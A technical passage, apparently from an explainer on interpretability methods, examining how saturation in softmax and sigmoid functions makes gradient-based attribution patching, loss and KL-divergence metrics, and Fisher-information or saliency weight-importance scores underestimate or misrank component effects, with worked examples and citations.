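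Kramár and colleagues describe an extension that would help with this. It estimates the effect of each connection between an earlier component and a later query or key, recomputing the softmax separately for each connection. But on short prompts, this multiplies the main part of the compute for these connections by about half the number of tokens.

Altering the slope of the softmax takes less compute and still passes some signal to earlier components. Edin and colleagues divide the attention scores by 2 before applying the softmax, but only in the backward pass. This flattens the weights, so the 0.98 in the example becomes 0.83. With the formula that *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) gives for this method, the gradient rises from 0.0196 to 0.070, and the estimate for lowering the score by 10 improves from −0.196 to −0.70. But the steeper slope applies to patches of every size. For a drop of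 only 0.1, the original gradient gives an estimate within 5% of the true effect, while the altered one gives an estimate more than three times too large. Edin and colleagues chose the change to imitate the effect of altering several attention scores together, so it isn't really meant to estimate the effect of a single patch.

The direction of patching also matters. For the sentence about the bar, AtP* did noticeably worse when Kramár and colleagues patched clean activations into the reference run than when they did the reverse, and they had no satisfactory explanation. Patching into the run where the behaviour is absent can fix a poor estimate for a simple sigmoid, but this result is a reason not to rely on that in a real model.

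### Positions that get almost no attention

The sigmoid is just as flat at its lower end. A position with a small attention weight α has a score gradient of roughly α times the difference between its g and the average. This gradient is close to zero, even though a large enough rise in the score would give the position nearly all of the weight.

The weight on this position reaches one half when its score has risen by log((1 − α)/α), which is very nearly log(1/α) for small α. This is because the ratio of its weight to the combined weight of the others starts at α/(1 − α), and each extra point of score multiplies that ratio by e. A weight of 0.01 needs a rise of about 4.6, and a weight of 0.0001 needs about 9.2. A linear estimate misses this growth because it adds the same small amount for every point of score. Starting from a weight of 0.01, with g equal to 1 for this position and 0 elsewhere,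 the linear estimate for a rise of 10 is 0.099, and the true change is 0.986.

This end of the curve matters for keys that work by not attracting attention. Suppose the key at an irrelevant name gives that name a very low score, so it receives almost no attention. A small change to that key has almost no effect. Replacing the key with one that matches the head's query could pull attention to the wrong name and change the answer. The softmax repair handles this case too, since it recomputes the attention weights whether the patch raises or lowers them.

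Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, use log(1/α) to explain a puzzling result in activation patching. Some methods train a direction to have the desired effect on the output, then replace only the component of a position's residual stream along that direction. This partial patch often changes the output more than replacing the whole vector does. Attention is one way this can happen. When a researcher replaces the whole vector, changes that raise a head's score and changes that lower it can cancel out. Patching along a well-chosen direction keeps only the changes that raise the score. If the resulting rise is comfortably larger than log(1/α), the head switches its attention to a position that it otherwise ignores.

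The proof approximates the score as a linear function of the patched vector, which is accurate only if the patch is small compared with the vector. It keeps the softmax nonlinear, so it can describe a large change in attention that the gradient at the starting point would miss.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also measured how much attention contributes to such effects in six models with up to a billion parameters. At each of 18,221 places in these models, they used gradients to calculate the largest effect that replacing any single direction should have. Trained directions exceeded this limit at 4,894 places. Holding all later attention weights at their original values removed 85% of the effect at those places. Gradients had therefore understated what a patch could do, and most of the effect came from changes in attention. The log(1/α) condition predicted where this would happen no better than simple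 measures such as the original attention weight, partly because the largest shift in attention often came in a later layer than the one the condition describes.

A large effect that the gradient misses at this end of the softmax does not always mean that the component is important. If the replacement key comes from a real reference prompt, the patch shows how the model responds to a key it produces on some inputs. A trained direction can move the attention in a way that replacing the whole vector would not. Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that a large effect of this kind is not, on its own, evidence that the model uses that position for the task.

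## What happens when the model is already sure of the right answer?

A language model turns its logits into probabilities with a softmax, the same function that saturates inside an attention head. A metric that depends on those probabilities can therefore be flat even if every head and neuron is in a steep region. This happens on the prompts where the model is most confident, and it affects every component's score at once.

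### The gradient of the loss

The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct next token. With z_c as the logit of the correct token,

log p = z_c − log Σ_j e^{z_j}

Differentiating this gives

∂log p/∂z_c = 1 − p, and ∂log p/∂z_k = −p_k for every wrong token k

If p is the probability of the correct token, log p rises half as fast as the correct logit when p is 0.5, and a thousandth as fast when p is 0.999. The gradients for the wrong tokens are no larger in size, because their probabilities add up to 1 − p.

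A component can affect the output only by changing the logits. If Δz_c and Δz_k are the changes that a linear estimate predicts for the logits, the estimated change in log p is

(1 − p) × (Δz_c − average of Δz_k over the wrong tokens)

The average weights each wrong token by its share of the remaining probability. The factor 1 − p is the same for every component on a given prompt, so it shrinks all the estimates without changing their order. This may be one reason attribution patching ranked components fairly well in the tests by Kramár and colleagues, who used the loss as their metric but mostly looked at one pair of prompts at a time.

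### A component that adds ten points

Suppose there are only two possible answers and the logit difference is 7 in favour of the right one. One component adds 10 to this difference, and the rest of the network adds −3. The probability of the right answer, p, is the sigmoid of the logit difference, so removing the component lowers p from 0.9991 to 0.047, which makes the model nearly certain of the wrong answer. Log p falls from −0.0009 to −3.05.

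The slope at a logit difference of 7 is 1 − p = 0.0009, so the linear estimate for removing 10 points is −0.009. The true change of −3.05 is more than 300 times as large.

If we take the gradient in the run without the component, the estimate is too large instead of far too small. The slope there is 0.953, so the estimated rise in log p from adding the component is about 9.5, roughly three times the true rise of 3.05. That would bring log p to about 6.5, which is impossible because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero. The estimate is too large because log p rises almost as fast as the logit difference while the model favours the wrong answer, but levels off once it favours the right one.

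With the logit difference as the metric, the estimates are −10 for removing the component and +10 for adding it, and both are exact. The logit difference equals log p(right) − log p(wrong). The term log Σ_j e^{z_j} makes log p level off, but it appears in both log probabilities, so subtracting one from the other cancels it.

### Averages over many prompts

The factor 1 − p is the same for all components on one prompt but varies between prompts, so an average over prompts gives the most weight to those where p is lowest.

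Suppose a researcher averages over ten prompts with two possible answers each. On nine of them, the model is already sure of the right answer, as described above, and component A contributes its 10 points. On the tenth, the two answers are equally likely, and component B contributes 1 point. Neither component does anything on the other's prompts.

| Metric and method | Component A | Component B |
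|---|---|---|
| Log probability, linear estimate | −0.008 | −0.050 |
| Log probability, true change | −2.74 | −0.062 |
| Logit difference, estimate and true change | −9.0 | −0.1 |

The linear estimate of log probability makes B look six times as important as A, but B's true average effect is 44 times smaller than A's. Dividing each prompt's estimates by 1 − p before averaging would correct this. With only two possible answers, this correction amounts to using the logit difference. Pruning methods that score weights by the gradient of the loss have a similar problem.

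With a full vocabulary, dividing by 1 − p is not always enough. The formula weights each wrong token by its current probability, so a token with a probability of one in a billion has almost no effect on the estimate. If removing a component would make that token the model's top answer, the estimate may still miss most of the effect.

### The rule and the exception

The earliest known description of this problem dates from 1988. Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, wanted to trim trained networks by removing the least important units, or neurons. They defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Measuring this requires a separate pass through the training data for each unit, so they looked for an approximation. They multiplied each unit's activation by a coefficient α, which is 1 in the ordinary network and 0 when the unit is absent, and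 estimated the relevance as

−∂E/∂α at α = 1

where E is the error. Since α multiplies the activation, this derivative is the activation times the gradient of E with respect to it. Apart from the sign, the estimate is gradient times input.

One of Mozer and Smolensky's test networks had four inputs, A to D, each either on or off. The output had to be on if A and B were both on (the rule) or if all four inputs were off (the exception). After training, one of the network's two hidden units responded to the rule and the other to the exception. They considered the rule unit clearly more relevant, because it accounted for 15 of the 16 possible input combinations and the exception unit for only one.

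The estimates are averages over 100 training runs, each from different starting weights. With the squared error, which was also used for training, the rule unit scored 0.029 and the exception unit 0.033, so trimming by this score would have removed the rule unit first. With the absolute error, the scores were 1.49 and 0.17, which correctly ranked the rule unit as more important.

The difference comes from the slopes of the two error functions. If t is the target and o the output, the squared error (t − o)² has a slope of size 2 × |t − o|, which shrinks to zero as the output approaches the target. The network always learned the exception last, so its remaining error was larger there than on the other fifteen inputs, and that one input dominated the total. Using squared error instead of absolute error made the rule unit's score about 50 times smaller, but the exception unit's only about 5 times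 smaller.

The slope of the absolute error |t − o| is always 1 or −1, however close the output is to the target. Using this error corrected the order of the two units, but the estimates are still inaccurate because the units themselves are sigmoids, which saturate. In another of Mozer and Smolensky's tests, one of four inputs fully determined the answer. That input's measured relevance averaged 5.36, but its estimate was only 0.46, even with the absolute error. Its estimate was still the highest, since the other three were close to zero.

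Mozer and Smolensky's estimate assumes that the slope at α = 1 stays the same down to α = 0. The size of the true effect is the average slope over that range. In the example with two answers, multiplying the component's 10 points by α makes the logit difference 10α − 3. The slope of log p with respect to α is then 9.5 at α = 0, 5 at α = 0.3 and 0.009 at α = 1. The average slope is 3.05, so the slope at α = 0 overestimates the effect and the slope at α = 1 underestimates it.

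### A metric whose gradient is always zero

Researchers often look for a *circuit*, a small part of the network that is enough to reproduce a behaviour. For this purpose, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, recommended a metric called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If P_clean is the model's output distribution in the clean run and P is its distribution after a patch, then

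KL = Σ_k P_clean(k) × log(P_clean(k) / P(k))

This is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It works for any prompt because nobody has to specify the right and wrong answers. Conmy and colleagues used it in an algorithm that removes connections between components one at a time and reruns the network after each removal. The algorithm measures every change exactly, so it doesn't need a gradient.

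The KL divergence is useless as a metric for attribution patching in the clean run. Its gradient with respect to the logit of token k is P(k) − P_clean(k). Before any patch the two distributions are the same, so this gradient is zero for every token, and by the chain rule the gradient for every component is zero too. Unlike the factor 1 − p, the gradient is zero no matter how confident the model is.

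Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced edge attribution patching in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. The method applies the linear estimate to the connections between components. They explained that the KL divergence is at its minimum when the model runs without a patch, so all its gradients there are zero. They used task-specific metrics instead, such as the logit difference.

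Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) make the same point in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, writing that in the clean run the KL divergence "(and its gradient) will be zero". But they use "zero gradients" more broadly, for cases where the loss is flat at a connection's clean activation even though replacing that activation would change the loss. Zhang and colleagues call this the "zero-gradient problem", and *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the loss as "locally flat" on the clean prompt.

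The name therefore covers both ordinary saturation and the KL divergence's zero gradient in the clean run. Saturation affects some components on some prompts, so a different prompt or metric may reveal them. The KL divergence has zero gradient in the clean run on every prompt, so the researcher has to take the gradient somewhere else. Hanna and colleagues do this by averaging gradients over blends of the clean and reference prompts.

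Adding the second-order term barely improves the estimate when the model is confident. With two possible answers, the curvature of the KL divergence in the clean run is p(1 − p), which is close to zero when p is close to 1. For the component that adds 10 points, the second-order term gives an estimate of 0.046, while the true change is 3.04. Zhang and Wang propose computing this term only for components where it is large compared with the first-order estimate. Here the first-order estimate is zero for every component, so their rule would select all of them and save no computation.

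### Comparing the metrics

The table shows the effect of removing the component that adds 10 points, as measured by four metrics. The last column is the estimated effect of adding the component to the run without it, with the sign reversed.

| Metric | True change | Estimate from the run with the component | Estimate from the run without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | −0.95 | −0.009 | −0.45 |
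| Log probability | −3.05 | −0.009 | −9.5 |
| KL divergence from the clean run | +3.04 | 0 | +9.5 |
| Logit difference | −10 | −10 | −10 |

Probability barely changes with the logits when it is close to 0 or 1. If the model were just as sure of the wrong answer without the component, local estimates of the component's effect on probability would be close to zero both with and without it. The same change in the logits has a much larger effect at intermediate probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

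A probability near zero also causes trouble for exact measurements, because it has little room to fall. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like the one about John and Mary. Two attention heads are known to make the right name less likely. Zhang and Nanda patched clean activations into the reference run, where the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that, however strong the head's effect. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which meant a fall of about 0.027. One of the two heads lowered the probability by only 0.022, so they missed it. They detected both heads when they measured the logit difference instead. When they replaced all the names in the reference prompt with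 unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer dropped to 0.0005, and they could detect neither head by probability.

The metric can also change where a behaviour seems to be located. Zhang and Nanda patched feed-forward layers, five at a time, while GPT-2 XL completed factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". The total effect at the last subject token was 4.3 times the effect at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.2 times when measured by logit difference. A researcher using probability would conclude that the model looks up the fact mainly at the last subject token, but the logit difference gives much weaker support for that conclusion.

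Log probability avoids the flat region at the low end but still flattens at the high end. In an example that Heimersheim and Nanda plot for GPT-2 Medium, log probability stops rising meaningfully once the right answer is the model's top guess. Accuracy and rank are worse for gradient methods because both metrics change only in jumps, and their gradient is zero between jumps.

### The limits of the logit difference

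The logit difference suits the linear estimate because the residual stream is a sum, and the logits are nearly a linear function of it. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that a component can easily add a fixed amount to the logit difference but not to a probability, because the effect on a probability depends on what all the other components are doing. The logits are not exactly linear because most transformers rescale the residual stream just before computing them.

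Using the logit difference also does not remove saturation earlier in the network. Syed and colleagues used this metric to compare estimated and measured effects in a small model that completes Python function documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27) and were, on average, about twice as large as them.

The metric has drawbacks of its own, even if researchers measure it exactly:

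- It can rise because the wrong answer became less likely. In the reference run the model usually favours the wrong answer, so a patch that simply damages the model brings the two logits closer together and looks like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest checking the two answers separately.
- It leaves out every other token. If removing a component made the model answer "the" instead of either name, the difference between the names might not change at all.
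- It counts changes that have no visible effect. With two answers, a fall from 20 to 10 scores the same as a fall from 7 to −3, but it lowers the probability of the right answer by less than 0.0001.
- It can go above its value in the full model. Conmy and colleagues saw it range from 1.5 to 5.0 while their algorithm was removing connections, compared with 3.55 for the circuit they were trying to recover. This made it hard to tell whether a removal had brought the circuit closer to the model's behaviour.

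Some tasks have more than one right token. In "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", any two-digit number above 17 is a good continuation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) follows the common practice of using the logit difference when the right and wrong answers are single tokens, and the difference between their total probabilities otherwise. But the probability difference saturates just as a single probability does. The logarithm of the ratio of the two totals would avoid this, since it keeps growing as the model becomes more certain.

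KL divergence can be used for all these tasks, and *Beyond Patching* favours it because researchers usually also judge the finished circuit by it. However, *Demystifying Variance* reports that in Pythia-160M, rounding sometimes makes a token's probability exactly zero, which makes the divergence infinite.

Conmy and colleagues consider KL divergence the least flawed of the metrics they tried, while Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference and call KL divergence reasonable. They all measured effects exactly, and either metric is defensible for that. For a gradient taken in the clean run, the logit difference is a much clearer choice, because KL divergence gives no ranking at all and the loss gives one that depends mostly on the hard prompts.

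A researcher can use one metric to choose which components to test and others to measure the effect of patching them. For example, they can choose components by the gradient of the logit difference, then patch them and record the probability and the KL divergence as well as the logit difference. Similarly, Mozer and Smolensky trained their networks on the squared error but computed relevance from the absolute error in a separate backward pass. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several metrics for every patch, since this adds almost no computation to the forward pass. When the metrics disagree, they trust the logit difference most.

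## Do weights look unimportant for the same reason?

Weights look unimportant partly for the same reason. The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight passes through the model's output, so it shrinks when the model gives the right answer a probability close to 1. Training is another reason, because it ideally ends at a minimum of the average loss, where the average gradient is zero for every weight, including those the network can't work without.

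The gradients on individual training examples need not be zero at such a minimum. Raising a weight slightly may lower the loss on some examples and raise it on others, and these effects cancel in the average. Researchers have therefore ranked weights using second derivatives, or by squaring the gradients before averaging them.

### The loss added by deleting a weight

In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990) wanted to shrink a network that read handwritten zip codes. They looked for the weights whose deletion would raise the training loss least. Deleting each weight in turn and measuring the loss would have taken too long, so they expanded the loss E around the trained weights:

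ΔE = Σ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢδᵢ² + ½ Σ_{i≠j} hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ + higher-order terms

Here δᵢ is the change in weight i, gᵢ is the average gradient for that weight, and the h's are second derivatives of the average loss. Deleting a weight w changes it by −w. If only the second term matters, the added loss, which they call the weight's saliency, is

s = ½hw²

The smallest weight is not always the safest to delete. A weight of 0.1 with a second derivative of 300 has a saliency of 1.5, while a weight of 2 with a second derivative of 0.5 has a saliency of 1.

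The formula makes three assumptions. Dropping the first term assumes that training has reached a minimum. Dropping the third assumes that weights don't interact, so that deleting several raises the loss by the sum of their saliencies. Dropping the higher-order terms assumes that the second derivative stays the same as the weight goes from w to zero.

Le Cun and colleagues deleted weights from the zip code network, which had 2,578 adjustable weights, starting with those of lowest saliency. The predicted loss matched the actual loss until about 800 weights were gone. After that, the prediction was too low, which they attributed to interactions between weights and to higher-order terms, which matter more for larger weights. Because of the deletion order, the good match covers the weights that matter least.

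Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, introduced Optimal Brain Surgeon, which keeps the interactions and adjusts the remaining weights to make up for each deletion. The saliency of weight q becomes

s = w² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

where H is the full table of second derivatives and [H⁻¹]_qq is the entry for weight q on the diagonal of its inverse. Without interactions, this is the same as ½hw².

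Suppose a network's output is w₁ + w₂, the target is 2, both weights are 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Optimal Brain Damage gives each weight a saliency of ½, which is exactly the increase in loss from deleting that weight alone. Deleting both increases the loss by 2, twice the sum of the saliencies. Optimal Brain Surgeon gives each weight a saliency of practically zero, because raising the other weight to 2 restores the output. A low Optimal Brain Surgeon score means the network could do without the weight after its other weights are adjusted, even if it uses the weight now.

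The interactions mattered in practice. Hassibi and Stork trained a nine-weight network to switch its output on when exactly one of its two inputs was on. In one trained network, Optimal Brain Damage chose a weight whose deletion left the network unable to do the task, even after retraining. Optimal Brain Surgeon chose a suitable weight in every network they trained.

Both methods still have the problem with confident answers, because they use derivatives at the trained weights. The loss is as flat at those weights as the KL divergence in the previous section. If a single weight supplied the 10 points in that section's example, ½hw² would predict that removing it adds 0.046 to the loss on that prompt, when the actual increase would be 3.05.

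### Protecting weights during later training

A network that learns a new task often loses its ability to do an old one. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced *elastic weight consolidation* to prevent this. During training on the new task, it minimises

loss on the new task + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ is the present value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value after the old task, and λ sets the overall strength of the protection. Fᵢ is the weight's *Fisher information*, the average squared gradient of the log probability of an answer over the old task's inputs. Squares can't cancel, so Fᵢ can be large even where the average gradient is zero. Near a minimum it approximates the second derivative of the loss. The penalty for moving a weight all the way to zero therefore has the same form as Optimal Brain Damage's saliency.

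Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested how well the Fisher information measures importance by adding random noise to the weights of a network that had learned one Atari game. The network's score held up better when they put most of the noise on weights with low Fisher information than when they spread it evenly, so the Fisher information is a useful guide. But noise added only to weights rated as completely irrelevant should have done no damage, and it did as much as noise placed mostly on weights with low Fisher information. They saw this in every game they tried, and concluded that the method was "over-confident about certain parameters being unimportant".

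### Confidently correct examples

Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, traced one source of such errors to the model's confidence. They looked at the last layer of a classifier, where each logit is a weighted sum of features. For a weight that connects a feature of size x to the logit of class k, the gradient of the loss is (p_k − y_k)x, where p_k is the probability of that class and y_k is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The weight's importance is then

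F = average of (p_k − y_k)² × x²

For the right class, whose probability is p, the first factor is (1 − p)², the square of the factor that shrank the estimates in the previous section. It equals 0.000001 at p = 0.999 and 0.16 at p = 0.6, so one example at p = 0.6 counts as much as 160,000 examples at p = 0.999 if their features are the same size. Mozer and Smolensky's rule unit scored below their exception unit for a similar reason.

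In Liu and Chang's case study, the model gave the right class a probability close to 1, and the last layer's weights had tiny importance for every class. They also averaged importance over all the training images of one class in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The weights for the right class still had the highest total importance of the five classes they list, but not by much. Their total was 0.219, compared with 0.136 for one of the wrong classes.

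An alternative, Memory Aware Synapses, measures how sensitive the overall size of the logits is to each weight. This avoids the softmax, but it also protects weights that produce very negative logits, which have almost no effect on the answer.

Liu and Chang reverse the sign of every logit, but only while computing importance. The right class, which had the highest logit, now has the lowest, so its probability is close to zero and its squared gradient is close to 1. With two classes, the squared gradient becomes 0.998 at p = 0.999 and 0.36 at p = 0.6, so the confident example now counts more. In the CIFAR-100 test, the importance of the right class's weights rose to 41.38, compared with 11.12 for the highest of the four wrong classes listed. The reversal is a heuristic, since it takes the gradient at an output that the model doesn't produce.

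They tested it on networks that learned new classes of images in stages, without access to the old images, and then had to tell all the classes apart. In 18 settings on three datasets, the final accuracy was 7 to 55 percentage points higher than with ordinary elastic weight consolidation. The largest difference, 66.18% compared with 11.44%, was for a network that learned 50 classes of ImageNet photographs and then five more groups of ten. A model that learned four tasks combining images and text also forgot less. Its accuracy on the second task fell from 73% to 67% by the end, compared with 52% under the ordinary method, and it learned the last task equally well.

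Some of these gains may come from larger importance values rather than better treatment of confident examples. Reversing the logits makes the importance values much larger overall, and multiplying every Fᵢ by 100 has the same effect as multiplying λ by 100. Liu and Chang show how accuracy depends on λ for their own method, but not for the original.

### How much depends on the variant

*On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares five ways to compute the Fisher information, which treat confident examples differently. The exact version averages over all the answers the model could give, weighted by their probabilities. For the correct class's logit, this gives p(1 − p), which is 0.000999 at p = 0.999 and 0.24 at p = 0.6. Confident examples still count for less, but by a factor of about 240 instead of 160,000.

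The "empirical" version uses only the correct answer from the training data, which leads to the (1 − p)² in Liu and Chang's derivation. Popular libraries use a cruder version that adds up the gradients of a batch of examples before squaring, so the gradients can partly cancel again. Liu and Chang based their experiments on one of these libraries, PyCIL.

van de Ven tested the variants on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes each, and chose the best λ for each variant:

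| Variant | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Exact | 84.9% |
| Exact, from 500 examples | 84.6% |
| One answer sampled from the model | 83.8% |
| Empirical | 83.3% |
| Empirical, in batches of 128 | 83.4% |
| No protection | 69.5% |

On an easier task with handwritten digits, every variant reached about 99%, but the batched variant needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact variant did. A researcher who copies λ from a paper that used another variant could therefore get poor results from a method that works.

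Wiest (2026) tested the effect of the weighting more directly in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*. The method divides each example's squared gradients by the squared size of the loss gradient at the model's output. Confident and uncertain examples then count about equally, unless the output gradient is so small that a stabilising constant dominates the denominator. With settings chosen on separate validation data, this change alone raised accuracy on the image dataset ImageNet-R by 2.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1).

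The tests used different datasets, and van de Ven's was easier because the network was given the task each image belonged to. Even so, van de Ven and Wiest both tuned the settings and found differences of about two points, so confident examples probably explain only part of the much larger gains that Liu and Chang report.

### The case for the local score

Giving confident examples little protection is reasonable if the weights will change only slightly. Wiest also notes that a small squared gradient correctly reflects a small change in the loss, but that later training can still make the model forget the example. The table shows both cases for two possible answers.

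| Probability of the right answer | Squared gradient | Loss added if the logit difference falls by 0.1 | Loss added if it falls by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 3.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.041 | 9.08 |

A fall of 0.1 adds about 390 times as much loss to the uncertain example as to the one at p = 0.999, and both answers stay right. A fall of 10 makes both answers wrong and adds only about three times as much loss to the uncertain example. The low score at p = 0.999 is therefore accurate for small changes but greatly underestimates the effect of large ones.

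Training on a new task makes many small changes to the weights, which can add up to a large one. Elastic weight consolidation computes Fᵢ only once, at the old weights, so the penalty on a weight with low Fᵢ stays weak even after training has left the flat region. Still, *Fishers for Free?* (2025) reports that weighting the penalty by Fisher information worked significantly better than protecting all weights equally. Local scores are harder to defend for pruning, because deleting a large weight is always a large change.

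### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

Some interpretability researchers try to divide a network's weights into parts that each carry out one step of its computation. To do this, they need to know which parts the network uses on a given input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which writes the full list of weights as a sum of vectors called parameter components. For each input, the method uses gradients to score every component, runs the network with only the highest-scoring ones, and trains those to reproduce the original output.

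Braun and colleagues used gradients because exact scores would need a forward pass for every combination of ablations. Their method found the known mechanisms in three toy models, but it needed careful tuning. They suggested that the gradient scores might be one reason for this, since they become unreliable when gradients are small, for example when a softmax is saturated. They named integrated gradients and masks learned for each input as possible replacements.

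Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) replaced the scores with ablations in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. They list three problems with the earlier method:

- It takes a lot of memory, because every component is as large as the whole network.
- It is very sensitive to its settings, especially the number of components to keep for each input.
- It relies on gradient scores, which are often poor approximations of causal importance. Wrong scores activate the wrong components, and training then teaches those components the wrong computations.

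The new method splits each weight matrix into simple pieces. For each input, a small auxiliary network predicts the importance g of every piece, from 0 to 1. The method multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1, reruns the network, and trains the result to match the original output. A penalty pushes g towards zero. So a piece can keep a low g only if the output stays close to the original when the piece is partly or completely removed, while other pieces are randomly reduced too. The paper contrasts this with earlier work by requiring pieces to be "ablatable to zero rather than just being degenerate locally", where "degenerate" means that small changes have no effect.

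Flat regions also caused problems in training the auxiliary network, which still relies on gradients. The network's output passes through a function that is flat below 0 and above 1, so Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey gave the flat parts a slight slope to make training more stable.

The new method recovered the known mechanisms in every toy model they tried, including two on which the old method struggled. They credit the improvement partly to dropping gradient scores, and also to no longer fixing the number of active components, training every piece on every input, and removing a separate penalty for complexity. They made all these changes together, so the results don't show how much the gradient scores contributed to the old method's failures.

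In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a language model with 67 million parameters. They added ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible, which tested more strictly whether the supposedly unimportant pieces could be removed in any combination. This matters when two pieces cancel each other out, because removing both may change nothing while removing either one alone changes the output.

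On average, the model needed 205 of about 10,000 active pieces at each token position. Randomly ablating the rest raised its loss from 2.71 to 2.84. A 20-step search for damaging ablations produced a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original model's output, but after 160 steps the divergence was 25. Some combinations of pieces with low predicted importance were therefore essential to the output, although random ablations seldom revealed this.

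## When does the estimate get the sign or the order wrong?

In most of the errors described so far, the estimate has the right sign but is too small. Researchers could still rank the components correctly if every estimate shrank by the same factor, but in practice some shrink far more than others, so a minor component can rank above a decisive one. Sometimes the estimate has the wrong sign, and a component that supports the behaviour appears to work against it.

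Let F(t) = M(a + tδ) be the metric after a fraction t of the change to an activation. The linear estimate is the slope of F at t = 0, and the patch effect is the average slope from t = 0 to t = 1. These can have opposite signs only if F changes direction in between. Sigmoids and ReLUs never change direction, and neither does the attention weight on a position as that position's score changes. Saturation alone can therefore shrink an estimate to zero but can't flip its sign.

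For screening, a wrong sign often does less harm than a wrong order. Kramár and colleagues rank components by the absolute size of the estimate and then measure the top ones, so they would find the true sign of any component with a large estimate. But Nanda also mentions keeping only the largest positive estimates, which would discard a component whose positive effect was wrongly estimated as negative before anyone measured it.

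An estimate's error can have a different sign from the estimate itself. For example, an estimate of 0.5 has the right sign but is too low if the true effect is 0.6. Zhang and colleagues found that, on a single prompt, attribution patching tends to err in the same direction for many components, so adding one constant to all the unmeasured estimates makes them more accurate. They also show that the likely size of each error is enough to choose which components to measure exactly, but correcting the remaining estimates also requires the direction of their errors.

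### A confident gate and an undecided one

Suppose the metric is the sum of two sigmoid gates, each with its own score. One component keeps the first gate wide open, and another pushes the second gate halfway open.

| Gate | Score before and after removal | Linear estimate | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 6 → −2 | −0.020 | −0.878 |
| Undecided | 0 → −1 | −0.250 | −0.231 |

Both estimates have the right sign, and the one for the undecided gate is nearly correct. But the undecided gate's estimate is about 13 times as large as the confident gate's, while its true effect is just over a quarter as large. A researcher who could measure only one component and used these estimates to choose it would pick the gate with the smaller effect.

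The estimate gets the order wrong here because the components act through different sigmoids. If two components push the same sigmoid in the same direction, the one that moves the score further has both the larger estimate and the larger effect.

A ranking by size can still fail if the components push in opposite directions. Suppose the metric is the probability of the right answer, the score for that answer is 2, and one component adds 3 points to that score while another subtracts 4. The linear estimates of the effect of removing them are −0.31 and +0.42, so the opposing component looks more important. The true changes are −0.61 and +0.12, because removing the supporting component changes the model's answer, whereas removing the opposing one only makes a likely answer more likely. When a model is already right, linear estimates of changes in probability tend to overstate the importance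 of components that oppose the answer relative to those that support it.

The estimate can also get the order wrong in real models. Zhang and Wang found that a GPT-2 attention head known to detect repeated tokens ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated the head's effect by a factor of 4.4.

### Past the best value

In the simplest case, the estimate gets the sign wrong because the metric has a peak and the component's activation is slightly past it. Let M(a) = a(2 − a) = 1 − (a − 1)², which is one minus the squared error of a component whose ideal activation is 1. At an activation of 1.2, the metric is 0.96 and its slope is −0.4. The linear estimate for removing the component, which sets a to 0, is −0.4 × −1.2 = +0.48, an improvement. Removing it actually lowers the metric to 0, a loss of 0.96.

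The gradient is right about small changes. Lowering the activation to 1.1 raises the metric to 0.99, because the component is slightly too strong. The estimate is wrong because it extends this trend past the peak at an activation of 1, below which further reductions lower the metric.

Training makes such cases plausible because it minimises the average loss, not the loss on each example. A component's strength may therefore be a little too high for some examples and a little too low for others. Where it is too high, a linear estimate can imply that removing the component would improve the model's performance, even if the model can't do the task without it.

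Adding the second-order term makes the estimate exact in this example, 0.48 − 1.44 = −0.96, because the metric is quadratic. The second-order term is three times as large in magnitude as the first-order estimate. Zhang and Wang use this ratio as a reliability score, and treat a value near 1 as a warning that curvature could change the estimate's size or sign.

Attention can cause the same kind of reversal. Suppose a new query changes a head's scores for three positions from 4, 2 and −4 to −4, 2 and 5. As the query moves from its old value to its new one, most of the attention shifts from the first position to the middle one, then to the last. The weight on the middle position starts at 0.12, reaches 0.74 halfway, and ends at 0.05. If that weight is the metric, the linear estimate of the change is +0.84, but the true change is −0.07. This can't happen when only one score changes, but a new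 query can change several at once. The softmax repair in AtP* would give the right answer because it computes the final weights directly.

### Effects that nearly cancel

A component's direct effect on the output can have the opposite sign to its indirect effect through later components. For example, a later head may partly undo what an earlier head wrote.

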